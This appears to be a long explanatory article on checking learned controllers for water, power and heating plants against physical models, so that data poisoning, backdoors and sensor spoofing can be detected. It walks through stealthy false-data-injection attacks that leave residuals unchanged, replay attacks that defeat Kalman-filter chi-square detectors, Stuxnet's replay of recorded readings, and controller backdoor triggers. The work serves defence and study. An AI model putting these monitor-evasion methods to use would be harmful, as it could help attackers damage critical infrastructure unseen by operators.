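# Checking learned controllers against physical and process models to detect data poisoning and sensor spoofing in critical infrastructure

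## How a plant is controlled and what a physical check compares

A learned controller is a control program whose rule for turning sensor readings into commands is learned from recorded data or by trial and error, instead of being written by an engineer. Power grids, water works, chemical plants and cooling systems are beginning to use such programs. Developers build the controller from past records or simulations, and once running, it acts on fresh readings every few seconds or minutes. An attacker who falsifies either the training data or the live readings can push a plant into a dangerous state without changing the controller's code.

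Engineers' two main defences are to compare the data and the resulting commands with a physical model, and to keep a simpler controller ready to take over from the learned one. The model consists of equations that describe how the plant must behave, such as those for conservation of mass, electric circuits, and the relation between a pump's flow and the pressure it adds. The comparison is useful because an intruder who changes a number in a network message still cannot make water vanish from a tank. This approach is called physics-based attack detection, and *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) collects the literature on it.

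### The control loop

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of industrial control in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, pump, breaker or motor) carries out the command and changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

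A single water tank can show most of what can go wrong with this loop. The example tank is in SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant in Singapore that researchers use as a testbed. Water enters the tank through a motorised valve and leaves through a pump, and a sensor measures the water level. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a digital twin, which is a running simulation kept in step with a plant's measurements, and gives alarm limits of 500 and 800 millimetres for the tank's level. A simple hand-written rule would close the valve as the level nears 800 millimetres and stop the pump as it nears 500.

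The controller in such a loop is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the valves, pumps and switches. In SWaT, each cycle takes half a second. PLC programs consist mostly of simple logic, timers, counters and a standard formula called PID control, which computes a command from the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change.

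Loops can also be nested. A supervisory loop may choose the set point for a lower loop, which then works to reach it. Learned controllers often work at this supervisory level, where decisions come every few minutes and a slow or odd output does less immediate damage than it would in a loop that controls a valve directly.

A plant also stores its readings and commands in a database called the historian. SWaT's historian takes one record per second. Operators use these records to study trends and plan maintenance, and developers use them as training data. Changing the records therefore may not disturb the plant immediately, but it can affect a controller that is later trained on them.

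### Where a learned controller gets its rule

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write a controller as a function

$$u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k),$$

where $y_k$ is the reading at time step $k$, $r_k$ the set point and $u_k$ the command. A PID formula and a large neural network both fit this description. They differ in where $\pi$ comes from.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its rule for choosing them, called a policy, to collect more reward over time. Few operators would let it experiment on a working plant, so developers usually train it in simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Every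 three minutes, it used inputs including storage temperatures, heat demand and energy prices to choose one of three settings for each of four components: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. This allowed at most 81 joint commands. The commands passed through the plant's PLC, which still controlled the pumps, valves and local temperature loops itself. In simulation, the policy supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the factory's hand-written rules. In a three-day run on the real network, it cost slightly more than the rules, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and missed the target temperature by a wider margin. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety for reinforcement learning that works without a plant model.

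Other controllers involve no trial and error at all, because an engineer computes the feedback rule directly from a log. Classical design first estimates a model from data and then derives a controller from the model. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) set out a way to skip the model for linear plants, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$. The engineer does not know the weights $A$ and $B$. What the engineer does have is a log of past commands, set side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, along with the states in which the plant received them, $X$, and the states one step later, $X^+$. A solver then looks for a matrix $\Theta$ that makes $P = X\Theta$ symmetric and positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive number, and that also satisfies, with $Q = X^+\Theta$,

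$$P - Q P^{-1} Q^{\top} \succ 0,$$

where the sign means that the left side is positive definite as well. The controller is $u = Kx$, with $K = U\Theta(X\Theta)^{-1}$.

The inequality is a stability test. Noise aside, every unfalsified log satisfies $X^+ = AX + BU$, so $X^+\Theta$ equals $(A+BK)X\Theta$, and the inequality then guarantees that disturbances die away under the command $u = Kx$. The log must also be varied enough to separate the effect of the commands from the effect of the states, which requires the rows of $U$ and $X$, stacked together, to be linearly independent. Because the method relies heavily on the log, if someone has falsified entries of $X^+$, the solver may return a $K$ that stabilises the plant described by the false log rather than the real one.

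An optimiser that only proposes set points affects the valves indirectly. It fits a model of cost or energy use to historian data, searches for the set points with the best predicted result, and passes them to an operator or to ordinary control loops. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, treats AI that makes recommendations differently from AI that directly influences control. It urges caution with direct control because problems can grow before operators notice them. Having an operator review each proposal is a safeguard, but a weaker one if the operator's screen displays the same false readings that misled the optimiser.

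### Spoofing, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks on all these controllers differ in when the attacker acts and what the attacker alters. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, mainly distinguishes attacks at the training stage, when developers build a model, from attacks at the deployment stage, when the model is in use.

In sensor spoofing, the attacker falsifies the readings that a deployed controller receives, either at the sensor or on the way from it. In the tank, the attacker might overwrite the level messages so that the PLC receives 600 millimetres whatever the true level is. The closest category in the NIST taxonomy is evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Spoofing is broader because the false reading can differ from the true value by any amount, and it misleads a hand-written rule just as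 well as a learned one.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes records that developers will later use to build a controller, a detector or a model. The live readings stay true. Suppose someone with access to the historian raises every recorded level by 100 millimetres. A controller that learns by imitating the log will then close the valve when the level is 100 millimetres too high, possibly long after the attacker has gone.

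In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the controller to misbehave when a chosen pattern appears in its input, then supplies that pattern after deployment. A poisoned tank controller might work faultlessly until it receives three readings of exactly 612 millimetres in a row, then open the valve and leave it open. Testers who do not know the pattern are unlikely to find it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment. An attacker who can alter the training code can also insert a backdoor, which is a risk when a plant pays an outside firm to do the training.

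### The residual and its threshold

A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the physical model's prediction. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes how a detector usually calculates the expected readings at each time step from the commands, the past readings and a model of the system.

For the tank, the model is a mass balance. The volume of water must change by whatever flows in, less whatever flows out. With the valve open and the pump running, 2.5 cubic metres enter per hour and 1.8 leave, so the volume must rise by 0.7 cubic metres per hour. The reported change in volume comes from the level sensor, multiplied by the floor area of the tank. In slightly simplified notation, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues define the residual as

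$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}}\right|.$$

They set the threshold, the size of residual above which the check fails, at 0.35 cubic metres per hour, or about 14 percent of the inflow. When the readings are accurate, the residual is $|0.7 - 2.5 + 1.8| = 0$. If an attacker freezes the level reading, the reported volume stops changing, the residual rises to $|0 - 2.5 + 1.8| = 0.7$, twice the threshold, and the alarm goes off. Without the check, the tank would gain 0.7 cubic metres every hour while the operator's display showed a steady level.

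The threshold must be above zero because pumps vary, sensors are noisy and the surface of the water ripples. If it is too low, false alarms wear down the people who must answer them. But any threshold above zero lets some false readings pass. If a spoofed level rises at 0.4 cubic metres per hour instead of the true 0.7, the residual is only 0.3 and there is no alarm. A falsification that keeps the residual below the threshold is called a stealthy attack.

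The choice of equation affects how far an attacker can falsify readings without being detected. Most readings in a water network vary widely with daily demand and pump switching, and this variation easily hides a moderate falsification. *PIA* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in such networks, argues for residuals built on relations that normally vary little, such as the pressure a pump adds at a given flow, or the agreement between two pressure gauges on the same main. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) points out that these checks are also limited by what the sensors measure. If a plant does not meter a flow and cannot infer it from a command, it cannot test any balance that includes that flow.

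### Checking old records and proposed commands

Before training, developers can also run the same mass balance over the historian's log and set aside every stretch in which the residual exceeds the threshold, because the log may have been tampered with. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, for example, allow for an attacker who corrupts up to 10 percent of the historian records used for retraining.

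The balance misses some poisoned logs. The log with every level raised by 100 millimetres passes because the equation compares changes in volume, which a constant shift does not affect. An accurate record of bad operation also passes. If an operator once let the tank run almost dry, that day's log obeys conservation of mass but is still a bad example for a controller to imitate.

The check on a command runs the model forward in time and compares the predicted result with a safety limit, whereas the other two checks compare predictions with recorded or live measurements. Suppose the level is already close to 800 millimetres and the learned controller proposes to open the valve and stop the pump. The model predicts a rise of 2.5 cubic metres per hour, which would soon take the level past its limit, so the check blocks the command. This is useful against poisoning and backdoors because a dangerous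 command fails the check whatever caused it. However, the prediction has to start from the reported level, so if an attacker holds that reading at 550 millimetres, the check will let through a command that overfills the tank.

Once a check blocks a command, something else must control the valve. A backup controller is a simpler, better understood controller that can replace the learned one and keep the plant safe. A decision module is the logic that selects which of the two controls the plant. In production mode, for example, the Darmstadt factory's PLC switches to the hand-written rules whenever the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C, and it returns to the learned policy once the temperature is back in range. CISA also advises operators to have failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual control. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear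 plants typically also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. This often means shutting the process down, whereas a backup controller is meant to keep it running.

### Why one residual cannot name the culprit

An alarm at 0.7 shows that the reading and the model disagree. It does not show which of them is wrong, or whether both are right about a plant that has sprung a leak. A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let $s$ be the error in the reported rise, $\ell$ the rate of any leak, and $m$ the amount by which the model overstates the net inflow. Then

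$$\text{reported rise} - \text{predicted rise} = s - \ell - m.$$

For the flat reading, the left side is $-0.7$. A spoofed sensor could produce this value ($s = -0.7$). So could a leak of 0.7 cubic metres per hour, in which case the level really is flat and the sensor is accurate. So could an outdated model that uses an inflow of 2.5 when the ageing valve passes only 1.8. With one equation and three unknowns, the check cannot identify the cause. The errors can also cancel. If the tank leaks 0.7 cubic metres per hour and an attacker adds the same amount to the reported rise, the residual is zero and no alarm sounds while the tank fails to fill.

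More instruments narrow the list of possible causes. SWaT has a flow meter that can check the assumed flows. If a meter on the inlet reads 2.5, the outdated valve figure is ruled out, and a second level sensor could help to distinguish a leak from a false reading. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including vibration and voltage readings, and against what they see and hear themselves. These checks help only if the attacker has not also falsified the additional readings. Analysts therefore use the term "protected measurement" for a reading or stored record that they assume the attacker cannot alter, and much of the theory depends on how many of these a plant has and where they are.

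Timing can also help distinguish an attack from wear. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues treat a gap between their learned model and the plant as a possible attack if it develops within an hour, and as a maintenance matter if it develops over weeks. This rule is reasonable, although a patient attacker could widen the gap slowly to imitate wear.

The same ambiguity arises without an attack. After calibration, the simulation of the Darmstadt heating network matched the measured electricity to within 6 percent and the measured gas to within 5 percent over two days. However, several fitted parameters had reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues interpreted as a sign of unresolved "model mismatch or measurement errors". Engineers who diagnose faults routinely face this problem, and *Controller Cyber-Attack Detection and Isolation* observes that their methods are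 similar to those that look for attacks as deviations from normal behaviour.

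## Checks built for faulty sensors, and the attacks that defeated them, 1970s to 2010

Engineers compared readings with physical models long before anyone worried about attackers. Sensors drift, cables fail and meters are sometimes wired backwards, so control room staff need a way to find the readings they should ignore. The methods engineers developed assume that an error large enough to matter will show in the residual, the difference between a reading and the model's prediction. That is mostly true of ordinary faults. But *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) notes that in more than four decades of work on fault detection, researchers designed for equipment failures, random faults and accidents. An attacker, unlike a failing sensor, can choose errors that pass the test.

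### Finding a bad meter in a power grid

To run a power grid, operators need to know its state. Schweppe and Wildes (1970), in *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, defined this as the voltage magnitudes and angles at every bus. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, and the angle is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Most meters measure other quantities, such as the power flowing along a line or entering at a bus, so they described an algorithm that estimates the state from redundant meter readings. When there are more readings than unknowns, the readings can also be checked against one another, and an inconsistency indicates an error. Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues (1975), in *Bad data analysis for power system state estimation*, divided the work into four operations: hypothesise a structure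 for the grid, estimate its state, detect whether anything is wrong, and identify what is wrong.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the method for a simplified, linear description of a grid called the DC power flow model. Put the $n$ unknown voltage angles in a vector $x$ and the $m$ meter readings in a vector $z$. Then

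$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $e$ holds the random errors of the meters. Each row of the matrix $H$ gives the reading that one meter would show for any given state. Its entries follow from the wiring of the grid and the impedances of the lines, so $H$ is the physical model.

The control centre then looks for the state that fits the readings best. The usual choice is weighted least squares, which minimises the sum of squared misfits and gives precise meters more influence than sloppy ones:

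$$\hat{x} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz.$$

Here $W$ is a diagonal matrix with an entry $1/\sigma_i^2$ for each meter, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of that meter's error. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the readings and the values predicted from the best-fitting state. In the water tank, the model's prediction came from known valve and pump flows, but in a grid, the prediction $H\hat{x}$ comes from the same readings that are being tested.

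To decide whether the residual is too large, the engineer divides each entry by its meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If the meters are sound and their errors follow the normal distribution, $J$ follows the chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom and averages $m-n$. (The $n$ is subtracted because the estimator has already adjusted $n$ quantities to fit the readings.) In the chi-square test, the engineer picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5 percent, and reads the threshold off this distribution.

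A pipe with two flow meters and no branch between them is about the smallest system on which the test works. The only unknown is the flow, and $H$ is a column of two ones. If each meter has a typical error of 0.1 litres per second and they read 10.1 and 9.9, the best estimate is the average, 10.0. The residuals are 0.1 and −0.1, and $J = 1 + 1 = 2$. With one degree of freedom the 5 percent threshold is 3.84, so the readings pass. If a fault then makes the first meter read 2 litres per second too high, the readings are 12.1 and 9.9, the estimate is 11.0, the residuals are 1.1 and −1.1, and $J$ rises to 242.

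The alarm is clear, but with two meters the residuals are the same size, so the engineer cannot tell which meter is broken. A third meter that reads 10.0 makes it possible to tell. The estimate becomes 10.67 and the residuals are 1.43, −0.77 and −0.67. The first meter has the largest residual, so the engineer drops it, estimates again from the other two, and the test passes. In a grid, where some meters affect the estimate more than others, engineers first divide each residual by its own expected spread. The procedure is therefore called the largest normalised residual test, and dates from the work of Schweppe's group in the 1970s.

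Large grids need both the test on $J$ and the test on each meter's normalised residual. The largest grid Liu and colleagues simulated has 1,122 meters and 299 unknown angles, so $J$ averages 823 even when nothing is wrong, and the 5 percent threshold is about 890. A single meter off by five times its typical error adds at most 25 to $J$, which is easily lost in its normal variation, but that meter's normalised residual will usually stand out.

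Power engineers knew that these methods had gaps. If only one meter gives information about some part of the grid, the estimator fits its reading perfectly, right or wrong, and the residual stays at zero. Errors in several meters can also be consistent with one another. Suppose the first two meters on the pipe both read 2 litres too high, at 12.1 and 11.9, while the third correctly reads 10.0. The test raises an alarm, but the accurate meter has the largest residual, 1.33 against 0.77 and 0.57. The engineer therefore discards it and keeps the two faulty meters, whose readings nearly agree.

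Researchers call these interacting bad measurements. In the 1980s they developed better ways to identify them, some using hypothesis tests for each suspect measurement and others searching through combinations of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version of their paper with the same title, observe that all of these methods still detect bad data by comparing the size of the residual with a threshold, so a small residual never triggers the search for faulty measurements.

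### The same test on a moving process

The grid check compares many meters with one another at a single moment. A tank with one level sensor offers nothing to compare in that way, but its level a few minutes ago, together with the commands since then, says a good deal about its level now. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of defences against replayed data, describe the standard way to use this. To the linear plant model of the previous section they add a random disturbance $w_k$ and sensor noise $v_k$:

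$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k.$$

The matrix $C$ plays the part of $H$ and turns the state into the readings that the sensors should give. A Kalman filter estimates the state by alternating between two steps. First it predicts the present state from the last estimate and the last command, $\hat{x}^-_k = A\hat{x}_{k-1} + Bu_{k-1}$. When the reading arrives, it computes the prediction error

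$$r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}^-_k$$

and corrects the prediction by a fraction of that error, $\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}^-_k + Gr_k$. The gain $G$ is large if the sensor is precise compared with the model, and small if the sensor is noisy.

With the valve open and the pump running, the tank from the previous section gains 0.7 cubic metres per hour, or 0.07 every six minutes. If the last estimate was 1.00 cubic metres, the filter predicts 1.07 six minutes later. If the sensor then reads 1.11, the prediction error is 0.04, and with a gain of 0.25 the new estimate is 1.08.

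The prediction error is the residual of a moving process, and the chi-square test works on it much as before. The detector scales each error by its normal variance and adds up the squares over the last $T$ readings:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} r_i^{\top}S^{-1}r_i,$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the errors in normal running, the counterpart of $\sigma_i^2$ for several sensors at once. With $m$ sensors and no fault, $g_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with $mT$ degrees of freedom. If the tank's prediction errors normally have a spread of 0.02 cubic metres and the window covers ten readings, the sum averages 10 and the 5 percent threshold is 18.3.

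This test easily catches a frozen sensor. The filter keeps predicting a rise of 0.07 while the reading stays the same, and the error settles at 0.28 cubic metres, fourteen times its normal spread. A slow drift is harder to detect because the filter corrects its estimate towards whatever the sensor reports. If the reading drifts from the true value by 0.002 cubic metres every six minutes, the average prediction error settles at only 0.008, which adds less than 2 to the sum. After ten hours the reading is wrong by 0.2 cubic metres, but the test has had little evidence of a fault. Tests that accumulate small residuals over longer periods are better at detecting such drifts.

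The weakness is tolerable in a worn sensor, since someone will eventually recalibrate it, but it seems more serious if an attacker is choosing the drift.

### False readings that obey the equations

In *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* (2008), Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry asked what control systems needed for security beyond what engineers already provided, and named attack detection as an open research problem. A year later, Liu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a concrete attack. They quoted a 2007 paper on bad data, which said that the squared differences between readings and estimates "often become significant" when measurements are bad, and they showed how an attacker could falsify readings while keeping those differences from becoming significant.

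Let the attacker add a vector $a$ to the readings, so that the control centre receives $z + a$. For any vector $c$ at all, choose $a = Hc$. Then the new estimate and the new residual are

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The attack makes the estimate wrong by exactly $c$ but leaves the residual unchanged, so the false readings pass the test whenever the true ones would have. Liu and colleagues named this a false data injection attack.

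On the pipe, $H$ is a column of two ones, so $Hc$ adds the same amount to both meter readings. When only the first meter was faulty, the readings were 12.1 and 9.9 and $J$ was 242. If an attacker adds 2 litres to both readings, they become 12.1 and 11.9, the residuals are 0.1 and −0.1, and $J$ is 2, the same as for the true readings. The estimate is then 12.0, so the operators believe the pipe carries a fifth more water than it does.

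The attack works however tight the threshold is, unlike the slowed-down tank reading in the previous section, which depended on a generous one. Even if the engineer tightened the threshold until sensor noise alone caused constant alarms, the attack would not make them more frequent. The vector $c$ can be as large as the attacker likes. The false readings are the ones that sound meters would give if the grid were in the state $\hat{x} + c$. Circuit laws permit that state, so checking the readings against those laws does not reveal the attack. The check can only establish that the readings fit some possible state of the plant.

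Adding $Hc$ to the measurements leaves the residual $r$ unchanged, so no statistic calculated from $r$ can detect the attack. The largest normalised residual and the combinatorial searches all start from $r$, so they fail too. Screening old records fails for the same reason. A log with $Hc$ added to it passes, just as the tank log does with every level raised by 100 millimetres.

Power engineers had known since at least 1989 that some mistakes in the assumed wiring of a grid do not show up in the residual. Liu and colleagues added the idea that an adversary could deliberately exploit such a blind spot, and worked out what that would require.

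The 2011 version shows that the attack does not need a perfect match. The attacker can add $Hc$ plus a small remainder that changes the residual by less than the slack operators leave for noise. This helps an attacker whose meters do not allow an exact solution. In simulations with at most a tenth of the meters compromised and a remainder that used up a tenth of the threshold, the largest possible error in the estimate was more than ten times greater in the biggest test grid than in the smallest.

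### Meters, access and knowledge

An attacker rarely controls every meter, and $Hc$ must be zero at each meter the attacker cannot change. Liu and colleagues tested how much this limits attackers, using five standard grid models named by their number of buses. The meters measured the power entering at every bus and the power at both ends of every line. The table shows how many meters the easiest attack needed. The last column gives the number of meters that guarantees some attack exists, whichever meters the attacker controls.

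| Test grid | Unknown angles | Meters | Meters for the easiest attack | Meters that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 4 | 20 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 4 | 374 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 4 | 824 |

Four meters can be enough for an attack even in the largest grid, which has more than forty times as many meters as the smallest, because a grid is sparsely connected. If a bus is connected by a single line, its voltage angle affects only four readings: the power entering at that bus, the power entering at its only neighbour, and the readings at the two ends of the line. An attacker who changes all four together can make the bus appear to feed in more power and the neighbour appear to consume it.

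The last column follows from counting equations and unknowns. The vector $c$ has $n$ unknowns, and each untouched meter adds one equation, which requires the false data at that meter to be zero. If fewer than $n$ meters are untouched, the equations always have a solution other than $c = 0$, so an attacker who controls $m-n+1$ meters is sure to succeed. By the same argument, if the operators can protect enough well-placed meters to determine the state from those meters alone, the only solution is $c = 0$ and the attack is impossible.

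Between those extremes, the attacker's chances depend heavily on who chooses the meters. An attacker who controlled a random 30 percent of them could construct some attack about 60 percent of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10 percent of the time on the 118-bus grid. Success became nearly certain above 40 percent of meters on the 300-bus grid and above 60 percent on the 118-bus grid.

An attacker needs to control more meters to cause a specific error than to cause an arbitrary one. Falsifying one chosen angle without changing the others took about ten meters in the median case, and fewer than 40 for any angle on the 300-bus grid. If the other angles could shift too, 27 meters were enough for any chosen angle. Falsifying ten chosen angles at once took 55 to 140 meters. Attacks were quick to compute. An ordinary PC of the time found the four-meter attack on the 300-bus grid in about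 a tenth of a second.

The attacker has to know $H$, which means knowing the grid's topology and line impedances. Power companies normally keep this information inside their control centres, and it changes often as equipment fails or crews take it out for maintenance. The attacker also has to alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on the way to the estimator. The 2009 paper calls both tasks non-trivial but adds that it would be wrong to assume that nobody can manage them.

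The results are also limited because all the simulations used the linear DC model. Liu and colleagues accept that attacks computed from this model may have limited effect on a large grid, where the true equations are noticeably nonlinear, although they cite follow-up work from 2010 that found an attack on the nonlinear model too. They also measured only the error in the estimate. Whether a wrong angle leads to a blackout depends on what the control centre does with it, and experienced staff may notice that something is wrong. In 2011 they concluded that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids."

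That was a fair assessment of the obstacles, but experienced staff offer less protection where a program acts on the estimate without human review. A learned controller that receives $\hat{x} + c$ will respond as if the grid were in that state.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, extended the idea to a plant whose state changes over time, monitored by a Kalman filter and a failure detector. The attacker controls some of the sensors and wants to destabilise the plant without triggering the detector. The error can grow without limit if the plant has an unstable mode, a pattern of deviation that grows by itself unless the controller corrects it, and if the attacker controls the sensors that would show that pattern. The attacker starts the deviation with a small push, then subtracts its growth from the readings. The filter's estimate stays near the target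 while the plant's actual state moves further away. This attack cannot cause unlimited error in a plant without such a mode.

### Replaying old readings

An attacker needs to know the plant's equations to carry out a false data injection. In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli also analysed an attack that doesn't require them. The attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then replays them to the control room while sending harmful commands to the plant. In the abstract for a *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compared this to intruders who record a security video and replay it while they steal.

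A Kalman filter often fails to detect sensor readings replayed from another day, even though it predicts the present reading from its present estimate, because the controller also receives the recorded readings.

Let the controller compute its commands from the estimate, $u_k = K\hat{x}_k$. The filter's next prediction is then

$$\hat{x}^-_{k+1} = (A + BK)\left[(I - GC)\hat{x}^-_k + Gy_k\right].$$

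When the attacker was recording, the same filter processed the same readings and obeyed the same equation. Call the difference between today's prediction and the one from the day of the recording $d_k$. Since the readings $y_k$ are identical, they cancel when we subtract one equation from the other:

$$d_{k+1} = (A + BK)(I - GC)\,d_k.$$

Today's residual equals the residual from the day of the recording minus $Cd_k$. If the product $(A+BK)(I-GC)$ is stable, $d_k$ shrinks to zero, and the residuals soon match those from a day of normal operation. Liu, Mo and Johansson state that the probability of an alarm during the attack then falls to the ordinary false alarm rate, so the detector does no better than raising alarms at random.

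For a plant with a single state variable, such as the tank, the product is always stable, because any working controller makes $A+BK$ smaller than one in magnitude and $1-GC$ lies between zero and one. If the product is 0.6, ten readings reduce the initial mismatch to 0.6 percent of its original size. The attack is risky only at the start, when a large jump from the true readings to the recorded ones might trip the alarm. Sinopoli's abstract assumes a plant in steady state, where readings from one hour are much like those from another, so the jump is small.

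In a plant with several state variables, $A+BK$ can be stable while its product with $I-GC$ is unstable. The mismatch then grows with every reading, and the detection rate approaches one. At 10 percent growth per step, the mismatch is more than a hundred times larger after fifty steps. The chi-square test therefore catches replay in some plants, but only by accident, because engineers choose the two gains for good control and estimation rather than to detect replay.

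Exact repetition should be a sign of a replayed recording, because real sensor noise never repeats digit for digit. But the chi-square test does not check for repeats, and an attacker could hide them by adding a little fresh noise to the recording. Watermarking is a stronger defense, in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. A recording made earlier cannot contain the plant's response to that signal.

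*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, what data they can read and what they can disrupt. False data injection and replay are almost opposites by these measures. An attacker injecting false data may need to tamper with only four meters, but must know the model. The replay attack that Mo and Sinopoli analysed requires no model, but the attacker must be able to read and overwrite every sensor and also send their own commands. Teixeira and colleagues tested replay and several other attacks on a laboratory process with four water tanks, as well as analysing them mathematically.

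Replay attacks showed that an attacker can fool a model of a plant without understanding the plant, which the grid result had not shown. The recorded readings are genuine, so they match the plant's physics and noise even though they are out of date.

### Stuxnet

When these papers appeared in 2009, Stuxnet, malware that replayed recorded readings, already existed, though hardly anyone knew it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2010 on the malware, which targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its purpose as changing the programs on a plant's PLCs and hiding the changes from the operators.

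Symantec later found an older version of Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) dates it from a copy that someone submitted to a malware scanning service in November 2007. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) adds that no anti-virus company understood the sample at the time. Symantec says the old version recorded values while the plant ran normally and replayed them during the attack so that operators would not notice anything unusual. Mo and Sinopoli analysed this method, which was in use at least a year before they published.

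It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain, and thought that Stuxnet could have been the cause. But the centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues cannot say whether the old version worked, but they take the later switch to a different method of attack as a sign that it had not fully achieved its goals.

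Despite the uncertainty about the centrifuges, analysts could confirm the deception by reading Stuxnet's code. Before Stuxnet, a plant manager could regard falsified process data as a theoretical problem. Symantec's dossier concluded that direct attacks on critical infrastructure were "possible and not just theory or movie plotlines." Stuxnet also weakened the idea that experienced staff would notice what the software missed, at least for staff who judge the plant by the values on their screens.

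The case shows that capable attackers will replay data, but the published analyses describe only deceived operators and a deceived control program, so how the chi-square test or another residual check would have performed remains unknown. Langner's account of the malicious code gives some indication. He places it on the controller itself, where it cut the legitimate program off from the real input and output signals. Any check that took its readings from that controller would have received the recorded data. An instrument connected to the process by a separate path would still have carried true values, provided the attackers had not reached it as well.

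## When a falsified reading can be detected at all, 2009 to 2015

The attacks published in 2009 defeated particular tests, which left open whether better tests would catch them. Over the next few years, control theorists worked out what can be learned about an attack from a plant's readings, whatever the test. They found that some errors large enough to matter appear in no residual anyone could compute, contrary to earlier belief, and that even an attacker who knows everything about the plant cannot hide certain others. Which errors can stay hidden depends on the plant's equations and on where its sensors are.

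### Readings that fit another starting state

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave the condition for linear plants. Their attacker can disturb the plant itself, for example by opening a valve, as well as change readings. If $a_k$ is whatever the attacker injects at step $k$, the plant model becomes

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Fa_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Da_k,$$

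where $F$ describes how the attack enters the plant and $D$ which readings it changes. Write $y(x_0, a)$ for the whole sequence of readings that follows from the starting state $x_0$ under the attack $a$. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

$$y(x_1, a) = y(x_2, 0).$$

The plant under attack started in $x_1$, but its readings are exactly those of an undisturbed plant that started in $x_2$. A detector receives only the readings and the commands, which are the same in both cases. So if a chi-square test, a neural network or any other program raised an alarm during the attack, it would also raise one on the undisturbed plant.

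Subtracting one case from the other gives a practical way to search for such attacks. The known commands cancel, and the difference $\delta_k$ between the two states obeys

$$\delta_{k+1} = A\delta_k + Fa_k, \qquad 0 = C\delta_k + Da_k.$$

A hidden attack therefore moves the plant in a way that adds nothing to the readings. Control engineers call these movements zero dynamics. In the simplest ones, the deviation is multiplied by a fixed factor $s$ at each step, so that $s\delta = A\delta + Fg$ and $0 = C\delta + Dg$ for some fixed vectors $\delta$ (not zero) and $g$. The deviation grows if $s$ is larger than one in magnitude and dies away if it is smaller.

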